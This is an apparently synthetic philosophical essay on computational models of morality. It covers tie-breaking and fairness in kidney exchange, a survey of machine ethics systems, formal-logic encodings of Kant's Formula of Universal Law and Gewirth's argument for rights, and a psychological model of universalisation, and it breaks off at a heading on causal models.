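# What computational models of morality must decide that moral theory leaves open

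## What a computational model of moral judgement is

A computational model of moral judgement is a procedure that takes a described case as input and returns a moral verdict on it, a ranking of the options, or a choice among them. Psychologists build such models to explain how people judge, while computer scientists build them to run in machines whose decisions affect people, usually borrowing the principles from moral philosophy. Because the procedure has to run, whoever writes it must settle everything its output depends on, including points that the underlying theory leaves open.

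Some patients have a willing donor whose kidney does not suit them, and kidney exchange programmes swap donors between such patient-donor pairs. The instruction "maximise the number of transplants" can leave open who receives a kidney. Suppose there are three pairs, A, B and C, where A and B could swap, B and C could swap, and A and C could not. Either swap yields two transplants, the most possible, so the instruction does not determine whether patient A or patient C gets a kidney. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses the same problem to introduce its field. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) reports that, in practice, the matching software returns one optimal plan and the quirks of the solver determine who is in it. In its tests of a system running over time, just shuffling the list of pairs before each run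 cut waiting times about as much as a method designed to spread the chances fairly.

One could reply that the theory is not at fault, because the two plans are equally good and either will do. That is a fair answer if the model only has to classify each plan as permissible or impermissible, but a model that must return a single plan also needs a way to break the tie. Also, anyone who thinks A and C each have a claim to a fair chance will deny that always picking A is as good as tossing a coin.

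Awad and colleagues use "computational ethics" to mean expressing moral theories, and theories of how people make moral judgements, as algorithms, then using the results to build machines or to understand human morality. Machine ethics is narrower and covers only building ethical decision-making into machines. Awad and colleagues consider it a benefit that "implementation forces designers and engineers to make hard choices", since a theory in prose can stay vague.

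A model can be written as a function $m: D \to V$, where $D$ is the set of possible descriptions of cases and $V$ is the set of verdicts. Because $m$ takes descriptions rather than the cases themselves, it gives the same verdict to any two cases that share a description, however much the cases actually differ. This gives the model a kind of consistency that moral philosophers usually demand, that cases alike in all relevant respects receive the same verdict. The consistency is worth having only if the description includes the relevant respects, which the builder has to choose before the procedure runs.

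### The problem and the procedure

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level defines the problem by specifying which outputs belong to which inputs. The algorithmic level gives a procedure for getting from input to output, and the implementation level describes the neurons or circuits that carry out the procedure.

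*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the levels with the problem of finding the best-tasting combination of ingredients at a salad bar. One procedure rates each ingredient separately and takes all those that score well. It is quick, but it ignores how ingredients taste together, so it can put sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple. Another procedure compares every possible combination. This guarantees the best salad, but 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years to check at one per second. Without a statement of the problem, we couldn't say that the quick procedure had made a mistake. Similarly, if a model of morality returns a verdict that looks wrong, we want to know whether the fault lies in the theory or in a shortcut in the program.

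A moral theory's place in this scheme isn't obvious, since an account of what is good is often also an account of how to act. One could take "do what is moral" as the problem and treat a theory such as utilitarianism as a procedure for solving it. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) do something like this in *Bounded Morality*, where they treat ethical theories as efficient strategies for agents with limited resources. Stenseke prefers to let the theory define the problem ("which of these acts produces the most well-being?") and leave the procedure open. His choice seems more useful here because it separates what a theory requires from whether any program could work it out. If theories are instead treated as procedures, comparing the moral success of two theories requires a standard that neither provides.

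Marr's scheme has rivals, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that cognitive scientists increasingly blur the line between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. The distinction still works well enough here, except for how a model represents a case, which is discussed below with the theories.

### What people judge and what is right

Descriptive ethics studies the moral judgements people actually make, and normative ethics tries to determine what is right. Models of both kinds can use the same formula, so the formula alone may not show which kind a model is. For example, Awad and colleagues present a descriptive model for cases where a person asks "what if everyone did that?". The model estimates how many people want to do the act and are in a position to do it, estimates the consequences if all of them did, and converts the result into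 a degree of moral acceptability.

The difference appears when a model's output doesn't match people's judgements. A German commission set up in 2016 ruled that self-driving vehicles must not use the ages of potential victims to decide whom to spare, while surveys found the public typically willing to save the young over the old. A good model would therefore take age into account if it were meant to represent public opinion, but not if it were meant to represent what the commission thinks right.

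It is also hard to say what a normative model should be tested against. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, consider lay opinion, expert opinion and the law as standards and find problems with each. Large parts of the world once considered slavery acceptable, ethicists disagree about fundamentals, and the law doesn't cover most everyday lying. Awad and colleagues propose revising formal principles and measured intuitions against each other until they cohere, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

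### The theories the models start from

Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes. In the most familiar version, act utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Rule utilitarians instead apply that test to general rules and then judge acts by those rules.

Deontologists judge an act by whether it accords with duties or respects rights, so they can consider an act wrong even if it has the best results. Kant's is the best-known deontological theory.

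Virtue ethics starts from character. It defines a good act as one that a person of good character would perform, showing traits such as honesty or courage.

W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, held that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises and not harming others. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that it holds unless a weightier one overrides it. Ross offered no general formula for deciding which duty is weightier in a given case.

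Particularism denies that general principles can determine whether an act is right, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it, or make no difference, in another.

These theories need different inputs. Tolmeijer and colleagues imagine that John tries to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed himself and so tells her the truth. A Kantian condemns what he did, although it turned out well for her. If the description of the case includes John's words and their effects but not his intention, no procedure can return the Kantian verdict. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) follows Marr in placing representations and algorithms together at the second level. That may be harmless for vision, but in a moral model the choice of representation partly determines which problem the model solves.

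### Building from theory, from judgements, or from both

Top-down models start from principles that people have already formulated. ETHAN, a system for aircraft without a pilot in control, handles cases where the rules of the air conflict. Its designers relate those rules to four ranked principles (do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property), and the program selects the plan with the smallest violation. More recently, *ApplE* (2025) set out concepts from applied ethics and features of events in a formal ontology, a catalogue of kinds and relations that a program can query. One can predict and inspect what top-down models do, but somebody has to translate loosely stated human knowledge into exact rules, and can mistranslate it.

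Bottom-up models use a learning algorithm to find a rule from examples. The builder supplies either cases with verdicts or rewards and penalties for the program's own choices. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, doubt that this avoids choosing a moral theory, because someone must still decide which features the system attends to. A system that records consequences but not motives already favours some theories over others. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, similarly notes that when a program learns from rewards, the designer has to write the reward function, and can write it only in terms of what the program observes.

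Hybrid models combine the two. In GenEth, a program by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, each training case pairs a more ethical action with a less ethical one and uses integers to describe the degree to which features such as harm or respect for autonomy are present in each. The program then infers a general principle from the cases. Researchers don't use these labels very consistently. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify GenEth as a hybrid, whereas Charisi and colleagues cite it as an example of bottom-up learning and write that they know of no implemented hybrid. They use the term more strictly, for a system that combines rule-based reasoning with statistical learning.

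### The state of the field in 2020

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and found 49 papers that describe an ethical machine in enough detail to build it. Their classification has 50 entries because one paper contains two programs. The entries divide by theory as follows.

| Theory behind the model | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Deontology, including Ross's duties | 15 |
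| Two or more theories combined | 12 |
| Consequentialism | 9 |
| No clear moral theory | 8 |
| Theory left for the user to choose | 4 |
| Particularism | 2 |
| Virtue ethics alone | 0 |

Of the twelve combined models, six give duties priority over consequences and one does the reverse. The other five specify no order, so they leave open what happens when the theories disagree.

Nineteen entries use only logic or explicit rules, six compute a score for each option and choose the best, five use only learning, three compare a new case with past ones, and one uses probabilistic reasoning. The other 16 mix techniques. Most of the models are top-down, and just under a quarter are hybrids.

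These numbers are uncertain, partly because the three assessors who classified the theories could not agree on four of the papers. A program's form can also be a misleading guide to its theory. One robot in the survey follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. These laws look like duties, but Nallur explains that the robot predicts the results of its planned actions and assigns a negative utility to each violation of a law, so the survey counts it as consequentialist. The selection criteria excluded models of human judgement that nobody could implement from the description, so the counts are weak evidence about moral psychology. More than half of the papers evaluate their system informally or not at all, so a model's inclusion in the table is not evidence that it works.

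None of the 50 entries is a large language model. No later count on the same scale seems to exist, since *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) still called this survey the only systematic review in machine ethics.

### How a theory can leave a matter open

A theory can leave questions unanswered. "Maximise transplants" doesn't cover A and C, and Ross gives no weights for his duties. The Andersons and a colleague ran into the lack of weights in 2004 with W.D., a program named after Ross. It recommends the act with the highest weighted sum of satisfied and violated duties, so it needs numbers that Ross's theory doesn't contain. Sets of rules also fail to cover situations that their writers never thought of. Nallur calls an agent "ethically complete" if it can deal ethically with every situation, and doubts that rules fixed in advance can achieve this. When a theory leaves a question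 unanswered, the builder has to add something, because rereading the theory more carefully won't supply the answer.

A theory can also have several readings. Suppose a hospital can save either two patients who will each live 5 more years in full health, or one who will live 20 more. If "the greatest well-being" means the most survivors, the hospital should save the two. If it means the most years of life, the hospital should save the one, since 20 years is more than 10. If the model multiplies each year by a quality weight, and the single patient's years count at 0.4, that patient's total falls to 8 and the hospital should save the two. Charisi and colleagues call moral theories "inherently ambiguous" and observe that a program can represent a general term only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. Adherents of an ambiguous theory can argue about which reading was meant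 all along, which they can't do when the theory is silent.

"Be fair" is ambiguous in this way, though the ambiguity does not always matter. In the case of A, B and C, a lottery that gives A and C a half chance each is best by every standard measure of fairness. Chang and colleagues construct another case with four pairs. The first and second could make a two-way swap, or the second, third and fourth could make a three-way swap, but no plan can include both. Always choosing the three-way swap produces the most transplants and gives the first pair no chance. A rule that maximises the smallest chance any pair has selects each swap half the time. A rule that maximises the product of the four chances, known as Nash social welfare, gives the first pair a one-third chance. If $x$ is the probability of the three-way swap, the four chances are $1-x$, $1$, $x$ and $x$, and their product $x^2(1-x)$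 is largest at $x = 2/3$. The expected number of transplants is 3 under the first rule, 2.5 under the second and about 2.67 under the third, so anyone designing a programme to be fair has to specify which rule it should follow.

Finally, a theory can determine an answer that no computer can feasibly compute. Some problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve them in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general algorithm for determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Other problems are intractable, which means that an algorithm exists, but the time it needs grows so fast with the size of the case that it is useless for large ones. Stenseke finds that most of the problems he derives from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are intractable, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

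That conclusion applies only to exact answers in the worst case. Finding the largest set of kidney swaps is quick if only two pairs may swap at a time. If three-way swaps are also allowed, the problem is NP-hard, so no one knows a method that stays fast on every large instance, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Exchange programmes still allow three-way swaps and run matching software every day. Many other intractable problems have fast methods that guarantee a result close to the best. But a builder who accepts such a result has made another choice that the theory did not make, since two plans that fall equally short of the best may leave out different people.

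All of this differs from ignorance of the facts. If nobody knows whether a patient's body will reject a kidney, doctors may be unable to decide even though the theory is definite. Better tests would help with that, but no test would help to choose between A and C. A rough way to tell the two problems apart is to assume that the description of the case is complete and correct, then ask whether a program that has to finish could reach a verdict from the theory as stated. Real cases often involve both problems. The laws of war forbid attacks that do harm out of proportion to the military objective, and Nallur notes that no known control program for weapons could make that assessment. Part of the difficulty is factual, because the program would have to predict how many civilians an attack will kill. Even with the exact number, it would still need a rule for how many deaths a given objective justifies,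 and the requirement of proportionality does not supply one.

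## Kant's and Gewirth's theories written in formal logic

Immanuel Kant's ethics is an obvious candidate for formalisation because its central principle resembles a test that any maxim either passes or fails. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "I will falsely promise to repay a loan in order to get money". Under the Formula of Universal Law, one of several versions of the central principle, people must act only on maxims that they can at the same time will to be universal laws. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in ethics* (1998), Kant claimed to derive every duty from this one requirement. Another version, the Formula of Humanity, has a formalisation based on causal models, which are discussed later.

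The standard example is a false promise to repay a loan. If everyone who needed money made such promises, lenders would stop believing them, and the promises would no longer get anyone money. Most readers can follow this argument in prose, but a program can't run it until someone has decided what the maxim contains, what it means for everyone to adopt it, and what kind of contradiction is supposed to result.

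### What the formula leaves to the formaliser

Many Kantians follow Onora O'Neill in taking a maxim to include an act, a purpose and the circumstances in which the person will act. Including circumstances lets people write maxims to suit themselves, which philosophers call the tailoring problem. A man could adopt the maxim of lying for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. This passes the test, presumably because there are too few John Does for their lies to damage trust. A formaliser who replies that a person's name is morally irrelevant needs a rule for which circumstances are relevant, and the formula doesn't contain one.

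A badly chosen description can also make an innocent maxim fail. Critics of Kant imagine a man whose maxim is "When I am a man, I will marry a man". If all men acted on it, sexual reproduction would end. Kantians answer that the man's real maxim is "When I love a man, I will marry him", which everyone can adopt. That may well be right, but Kantians use their knowledge of marriage to reach this answer, and a program would need that knowledge too.

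Universalising a maxim requires specifying who "everyone" is. It could mean every living person, everyone in the same circumstances or everyone with the same purpose. It must also be clear which other details of the maxim to generalise. If Karli plans to make a false promise to her friend Jan, the universal version is presumably not that everyone makes false promises to Jan.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, sorts interpretations of the contradiction into logical, teleological and practical ones. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if nobody could perform the act in a world where everyone did it. False promising fails because the practice of promising would no longer exist. Killing stays possible however many people do it, so this reading has difficulty ruling out the maxim of a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. On the teleological reading, the contradiction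 is a conflict with purposes that rational agents have by nature, such as happiness, so this reading needs a theory of what those purposes are.

On the practical reading, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone adopted the maxim. The mother can only sleep if she is alive, and in a world where all mothers killed noisy children, her own mother might have killed her. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, defends this reading. Both formalisations below adopt it, but Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, treats the choice of reading as nearly settled, while Olson describes philosophers as divided.

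### Singh's definitions

Singh wrote the formula in Isabelle, a proof assistant. A person states definitions and axioms and builds proofs from them, and the program checks every step. Isabelle can also search for proofs itself, and its companion tool Nitpick looks for small counterexamples. Singh's definitions build on a deontic logic, which is a logic of obligation. Its central expression $O\{A \mid B\}$ means that $A$ is obligatory in context $B$. The logic evaluates statements at possible worlds, which are different ways things might be.

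A maxim is a triple $M = (C, A, G)$ of circumstances, act and goal. The remaining definitions build on one another:

- An agent $s$ wills $M$ if $C \rightarrow A(s)$, so whenever the circumstances hold, $s$ performs the act.
- $M$ is effective for $s$ if $\text{will}(M, s) \leftrightarrow G$, so the goal comes about if and only if $s$ wills the maxim.
- $M$ is not universalisable for $s$ if, whenever everyone wills $M$, $M$ is not effective for $s$.
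- The Formula of Universal Law then states that if a well-formed maxim is not universalisable, it is prohibited. (Well-formedness comes up below.)

The arrow is the ordinary "if ... then" of logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. Someone who is never short of money therefore counts as willing every maxim for people who are short of money, including the one about false promises. Singh's proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the circumstances hold at every world. In the code, only the act has a slot for a person, so when the maxim becomes universal, everyone performs the act, but the circumstances and the goal remain those of the original agent.

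To prove that lying is wrong, Singh has to add facts. She defines a lie as knowingly saying something false for a goal that requires somebody to believe it. She also assumes that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. In the universalised world, nobody believes the lie, so the goal fails and the formula prohibits the maxim.

The "if and only if" in the definition of effectiveness doesn't properly exclude goals that would have come about anyway, though that seems to be its purpose. In a world where everyone wills the maxim, the agent wills it too, so the left side of $\text{will}(M, s) \leftrightarrow G$ is true, and the whole statement is true exactly when $G$ is. Suppose a man lies in job interviews to be hired. If all applicants lied, employers might ignore interviews and hire him for his exam results. The maxim would then count as effective and pass the test, even though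 the lie achieved nothing.

That result follows if one applies the definition world by world. As printed, however, the definition requires willing and goal to match at *every* world, which leads to the opposite mistake. One example is the maxim "when the soil is dry, I will water the garden so that the plants live". There is surely some possible world where I don't bother and a neighbour waters the plants instead. The plants then live without my willing the maxim, so the maxim is ineffective however other people behave, and the formula forbids me to water the garden. The definition doesn't capture whether the act brings about the goal on either reading. Olson makes a related criticism and treats causation as a separate notion.

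### Circumstances that already contain the act

While building the system, Singh discovered that the formula was inconsistent if it applied to every maxim. The inconsistency came from maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". She therefore restricted the formula to well-formed maxims, a category that excludes these. She found no discussion of the point in the Kantian literature.

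The maxim "when I am running, I will run in order to square the circle" shows how a contradiction might arise. The goal is impossible, so the maxim isn't universalisable and the formula prohibits it. Not running is then obligatory in a context where I am running, but the underlying logic rules out obligations that nobody could fulfil in their own context.

Singh concludes that such maxims can't guide action and so are the wrong kind of principle to test. She presents this as a philosophical insight that the software helped her find. Her claim has some merit, but the inconsistency in my running example comes as much from the logic's ban on unfulfillable obligations as from Kant. A logic that allowed such obligations would produce a silly prohibition instead of a contradiction.

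The definition of well-formedness has a problem of its own. Singh glosses it as requiring that the circumstances not contain the act and goal, but the printed condition is

$$\forall w\,\big(\neg(C \rightarrow G) \wedge \neg(C \rightarrow A(s))\big)\,w.$$

A conditional of this kind is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. So a maxim is well-formed for $s$ only if, at every possible world, the circumstances hold, the goal is unmet and $s$ does not perform the act. Therefore $s$ does not will the maxim at any world. "Everyone wills $M$" is then never true, and "whenever everyone wills $M$, it is not effective" is trivially true. Taken literally, the formula prohibits every maxim it applies to. Nitpick's counterexample, which shows that the formula goes beyond the base logic, fits this reading because its circumstances are true and its act and goal are false.

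Singh probably meant that the circumstances must not *guarantee* the act or the goal. This puts the negation outside the quantifier, giving $\neg\forall w\,(C \rightarrow G)\,w$ for the goal and a matching formula for the act. The change is small, but one would have to check again whether the formula is consistent.

This matters for her two showpiece results, which follow Korsgaard. The first is that joking is permissible although lying isn't, because the purpose of a joke is amusement and doesn't depend on anyone believing it. The second is that you may lie to a murderer who comes to your door looking for his victim. He is hiding what he intends, so you are really lying to a liar. (Korsgaard restricts the argument to this case and thinks that you should refuse to answer a murderer who announces his plans.)

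Both positions are attractive, but Singh's version of the formula only lets us infer a prohibition from a failed test, so it can't establish that anything is permissible. The proof about joking doesn't cite the formula, only the structure of the maxim, its well-formedness and the definition of a joke. I suspect these contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them. If "the goal requires someone to believe this" is also an ordinary conditional, then a goal that is false at every world requires everything, and no well-formed maxim can be a joke. Isabelle can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but the author still has to check that the definitions mean what she intended.

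### Singh's tests

Singh compared her version with two others, using eight tests drawn from the philosophical literature and moral intuition. One was the deontic logic with nothing added. The other was a formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976, which she implemented in Isabelle. Kroy's central idea is that if an act is permissible for someone, it is permissible for everyone. Olson thinks this formalises a more trivial Golden Rule rather than Kant's theory.

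| Test | Logic alone | Kroy | Singh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The formula adds something to the base logic | no | yes | yes |
| Obligations apply to all people alike | no | yes | yes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | no | no | yes |
| A duty to do A and a duty to do B equal a duty to do both | no | no | yes |
| It prohibits acts that not everyone could perform | no | no | yes |
| It represents maxims and not just acts | no | no | yes |
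| It can prohibit acts that rest on a convention, like promising | no | no | yes |
| It can prohibit natural acts, like killing | no | no | yes |

The result is less impressive than it looks because Singh wrote her version with these tests in mind and checked it against them as she went. The tests also overlap, since Singh herself proves that the fourth implies the third. Two of them require only that the system *can* prohibit acts of some kind, and a formula that prohibits every maxim in its scope will do well on those. No test in the table checks whether the system avoids prohibiting innocent maxims. The comparison does support her complaint that Kroy's version evaluates acts, whereas Kant evaluated maxims.

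### Olson's logic and the false promise

Olson posted a different formalisation as a preprint in April 2026. It leaves circumstances out of the maxim because including them invites tailoring, so a maxim is just "I will do this act for this purpose". Karli's maxim $M$ is to make Jan a false promise in order to have travel money.

To universalise a maxim, Olson replaces the names in it with variables. The agent and anything named in the purpose become "every", and anything named only in the act becomes "some". Karli's maxim turns into the universal law

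$$UL(M) = \forall a_1\,\big(\text{Wills}(a_1, \text{HasMoney}(a_1)) \rightarrow \exists a_2\,\text{Does}(a_1, \text{falsePromise}(a_2))\big),$$

or in English, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. This deals neatly with Jan.

The maxim is permissible if and only if Karli can will both $UL(M)$ and $M$ without contradiction, given a set of background facts. In this logic, someone who wills a thing also wills whatever follows from it, and can't also will its opposite. Acting for a purpose implies that the act causes the purpose.

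None of this yields a contradiction until somebody supplies facts about promises. Olson adds three:

- Someone besides Karli wants travel money.
- A promise to repay gets a person travel money only if the other party believes it.
- People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

Suppose Karli wills the universal law. The other person who wants travel money then makes a false promise, so by the third fact nobody believes promises to repay. By the second fact, promising doesn't get anyone travel money. Karli therefore wills a world in which her false promise is not a means of getting money. But she also wills to act on her maxim, which implies that the promise is a means of getting money. This contradiction makes her maxim impermissible.

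The conclusion is the expected one, but it doesn't depend on the universal law. Under Olson's rules, acting on a maxim includes performing the act, so in willing her own maxim Karli already wills one false promise. According to the third fact, a single false promise anywhere destroys belief in promises. The contradiction therefore follows from her maxim and the last two facts alone, even if nobody else wants money. Kant, however, objected that a false promise works for one person only as long as others don't make them too. The third fact also makes honest borrowing wrong. Once anyone has made a false promise, no promise can get money, so a sincere promise to repay, made "for the purpose of having money", becomes contradictory too.

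Olson recognises that the practice of promising survives occasional broken promises and wants to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". That seems like the right fix, although the modeller would then have to decide how many false promises would make people stop believing promises.

Universalisation matters more in Olson's second example, in which Karli wants to murder the other candidate for a job so that she can get it and keep it securely. If everyone did this, anyone else who wanted the job would murder Karli, so she wouldn't hold it securely. The proof needs the assumption that someone else wants the job, which Olson justifies by saying that Karli can never be certain that no one else does.

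A third example is never helping others, in order to have leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But people need help to stay alive, and only the living can will anything. Here the contradiction involves something that all willing requires, rather than the link between the act and its purpose. Kantians call this a contradiction in the will, as opposed to a contradiction in conception, and they think it supports a looser duty to help some people sometimes. Olson's version draws this distinction, but Singh's doesn't. Because the logic defines an obligation as a ban on omitting an act *for a given purpose*, the duty Olson's version derives is to help someone in order to have leisure, which is not how any Kantian would put it.

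Leaving out circumstances doesn't prevent tailoring either. Olson's procedure replaces names but not descriptions, so a person could shrink "everyone" to one person by writing a very specific purpose, such as "to have money for a trip that only I would take". The act can also be redescribed. Olson gives the example of a murder described as "karli destroys a collection of cells", which might make it permissible, and accepts that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement. Both Olson and Singh leave formulating the maxim to the user, who therefore makes much of the moral judgement.

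### What people mean by "what if everyone did that?"

People who have never read Kant also ask what would happen if everyone did the same. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) presents the descriptive model of this question, mentioned in the previous section.

If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but that doesn't make it wrong to be a dentist. Olson's procedure has trouble with this case. If Karli's maxim is to practise dentistry in order to earn a living, then under its universal law everyone who wants to earn a living practises dentistry, and it's hard to see how anyone could earn one that way. A Kantian would want to add circumstances to the maxim, such as a shortage of dentists, but Olson has removed circumstances from maxims. Levine and colleagues instead suppose that people ask what would happen if everyone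 *felt free* to do the act. Most people already feel free to become dentists but don't want to.

So the model needs the number of interested people, $n_i$, meaning those who would do the act if they felt free to. It also needs a function $U(n)$ for the total utility if $n$ people do it. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau\,(U(0) - U(n_i)) + \beta}},$$

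where $\tau$ determines how strongly utility affects judgement and $\beta$ is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. Suppose $\tau = 2$, $\beta = 0$ and $U(0) = 0$. If the few people who are interested would raise utility to 0.5 by acting, the probability is 0.73. If there are many of them and they would lower it to −1, the probability is 0.12. How many people actually do the act doesn't enter the formula.

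To test this, Levine and colleagues used what they call threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. In one story, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each catch many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish are certain to die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others have no interest in using it. In the second version, they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish.

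John's act has the same consequences in both versions, and no rule forbids it. Yet 76% of participants found it acceptable when the others weren't interested, compared with 44% when they were. Another experiment held interest constant and varied whether the lake had a threshold. Approval was 93% without a threshold and 51% with one. This is evidence against the explanation that participants copied the other fishers' apparent disapproval.

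Another experiment bears on the practical reading of Kant. John now runs a tour boat and can raise his profits with a new motor oil. If everyone used the oil, the fish would die and the fishermen would suffer, but John's tours would go on as before. He would still achieve his purpose, so his maxim contains no contradiction on the practical reading. On that reading, a fisherman would be wrong to use the oil to increase his profits from fish. Participants didn't draw this distinction. Approval of John's act fell from 71% when interest was low to 42% when it was high, and the fall was similar in the version where he was a fisherman. They seem to have cared about everyone's welfare, not just whether John would defeat his own purpose.

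A Kantian can answer that popular opinion isn't the test of a moral theory, or that John's maxim goes wrong in some other way. But the result makes it harder to claim that the practical reading captures what ordinary people mean when they ask this question. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* groups ordinary people's reasoning with theories in which morality is what everyone could agree to. Levine and colleagues leave open whether people add up everyone's welfare or imagine a bargain among those affected.

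The evidence also covers only a minority of participants. When each person judged six versions with different numbers of interested people, 55% approved every time, 18% disapproved every time, and 27% changed their answer. Levine and colleagues fitted the model only to the 27%. In that group, approval dropped mostly around the threshold, as predicted, and the model fitted better with utilities that other participants had estimated than with idealised ones. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing control questions (half of the 700 recruits in this experiment). This was reasonable, because someone who doesn't believe that the others will abstain is judging a different case, but it makes it harder to estimate what share of people universalise in ordinary life.

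The researchers tested children aged 4 to 11 with a story about taking a rock from a path. The children were more likely to approve when no other child wanted a rock, but the effect was again modest. Of the children who judged both versions, 79% gave the same answer twice, 14% changed in the predicted direction and 6% changed in the opposite direction.

The rule can be tailored here too. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule to universalise could be that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may, or that everybody may on 17 July. Levine and colleagues don't know how people choose among these rules. In their experiments, participants learn from the story how many others are interested in the hook, which settles the choice.

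### Gewirth's argument for rights

The twentieth-century American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to do without a moral starting point altogether. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of contradiction, accept what he called the Principle of Generic Consistency, according to which all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. His claim has met with "widespread scepticism", as *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) acknowledges. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, rebuilt the argument in Isabelle to see whether it is valid. They took its main steps, with their original numbers, from a book by Deryck Beyleveld:

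- (1) I act voluntarily for some purpose.
- (2) That purpose is good, in the sense that I value it.
- (3) I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
- (4) My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
- (5) I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being, so others ought not to interfere with them.
- (13) Every agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being.

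Gewirth held that agents must accept these statements just because of what it is to be an agent. To capture this necessity, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used the philosopher David Kaplan's notion of indexical validity. A sentence is indexically valid if it is true whenever anyone uses it. "I am here now" is an example, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. After they wrote the premises as indexically valid sentences and made several additions, Isabelle confirmed the proof in under a second.

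The biggest addition comes between steps (4) and (5). Gewirth supplied the premises that people value their purposes and whatever they need to achieve them. These premises lead to step (4), which is about what I value, whereas step (5) is about what ought to happen. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller connect the two with an axiom stating that if something is possible, then it ought to be the case on the condition that it is good for an agent a priori, meaning almost by definition. *Theory GewirthArgument*, the commented code of the proof, describes this as the weakest implicit premise they had been able to find.

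I think this is a gap in the argument, because Gewirth's own text makes the same jump from valuing to obligation. The encoding also makes the jump look smaller than it is. Its "ought" applies to states of affairs and doesn't specify who has the duty. The proof moves from "my well-being ought to obtain" to "it ought to be that nobody interferes with my well-being", which is how the code defines a right. A sceptic could agree that I have reason to pursue my well-being and still ask why that gives *you* a duty. The logic can't express this question, because it treats my reason and your duty as the same kind of "ought".

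Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also added another missing premise, one that fits Gewirth's theory better than the previous addition. The familiar principle that "ought" implies "can" wasn't strong enough for the proof, so they replaced it with the principle that if something ought to be so, it also ought to be *possible*. Gewirth wrote something close to this himself, that if I ought to do something, I ought to be free to do it.

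The axiom about interference states that someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is not actually possible. The "only if" half is reasonable, because successful interference prevents things. The other half implies that when an incurable illness makes my well-being impossible, someone must be interfering with it. This looks like a flaw in the encoding, since nothing in Gewirth's steps commits him to it. The axiom also has to hold in a stronger sense than the others. When it was assumed to be only indexically valid, the software could neither prove nor refute the argument.

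Other additions come from the choice of logic. In the deontic logic used here, nothing impossible or necessary can be obligatory, so the proof needs axioms saying that each agent could have freedom and well-being and could lack them. These axioms are plausible, and a different logic might not need them. To make the argument logically correct, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also added an axiom that being an agent is an essential property of whoever has it, so that if I regard myself as an agent, everyone else must regard me as one too. This axiom is more questionable than the ones about possibility, because recognising other agents is part of what Gewirth's conclusion requires.

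Gewirth claimed that the move from "I" to everyone rests on logic alone. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that it does, and they prove a weak and a strong version of the conclusion. The weak version states that every agent can truly say "I have a right to freedom and well-being". This follows by pure generalisation, because the proof works for whichever agent is speaking. But if everyone claims rights for themselves, it doesn't yet follow that I must respect yours.

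Deriving that one agent accepts another's claim requires the strong version, in which each agent must accept that *all* agents have the right, and *Theory GewirthArgument* uses it for this step. The strong version can be proved because the axiom linking goodness to obligation covers every agent from every point of view. If your well-being is necessarily good for you, then it ought to obtain from my standpoint too. An egoist who accepted the axiom only for himself could grant the weak conclusion and reject the strong one. So the step from "I" to "everyone" needs no further moral principle, but only because the axiom is already general.

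Nitpick found a model with two worlds and one person in which all the axioms hold, so the proof does not depend on a contradiction among them.

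## Representing cause, intention and harm

A program cannot apply rules such as "do not harm anyone" and "do not use a person merely as a means" until somebody has defined harming and using. If a bystander lets a runaway trolley hit five people, whether he has harmed them depends partly on whether an omission can be a cause. Someone who pushes a man into the trolley's path uses him to save the five but perhaps doesn't intend his death, which matters if the rule forbids only intended deaths. Many attempts to define these notions for a computer start from causal models.

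### The trolley in a causal model

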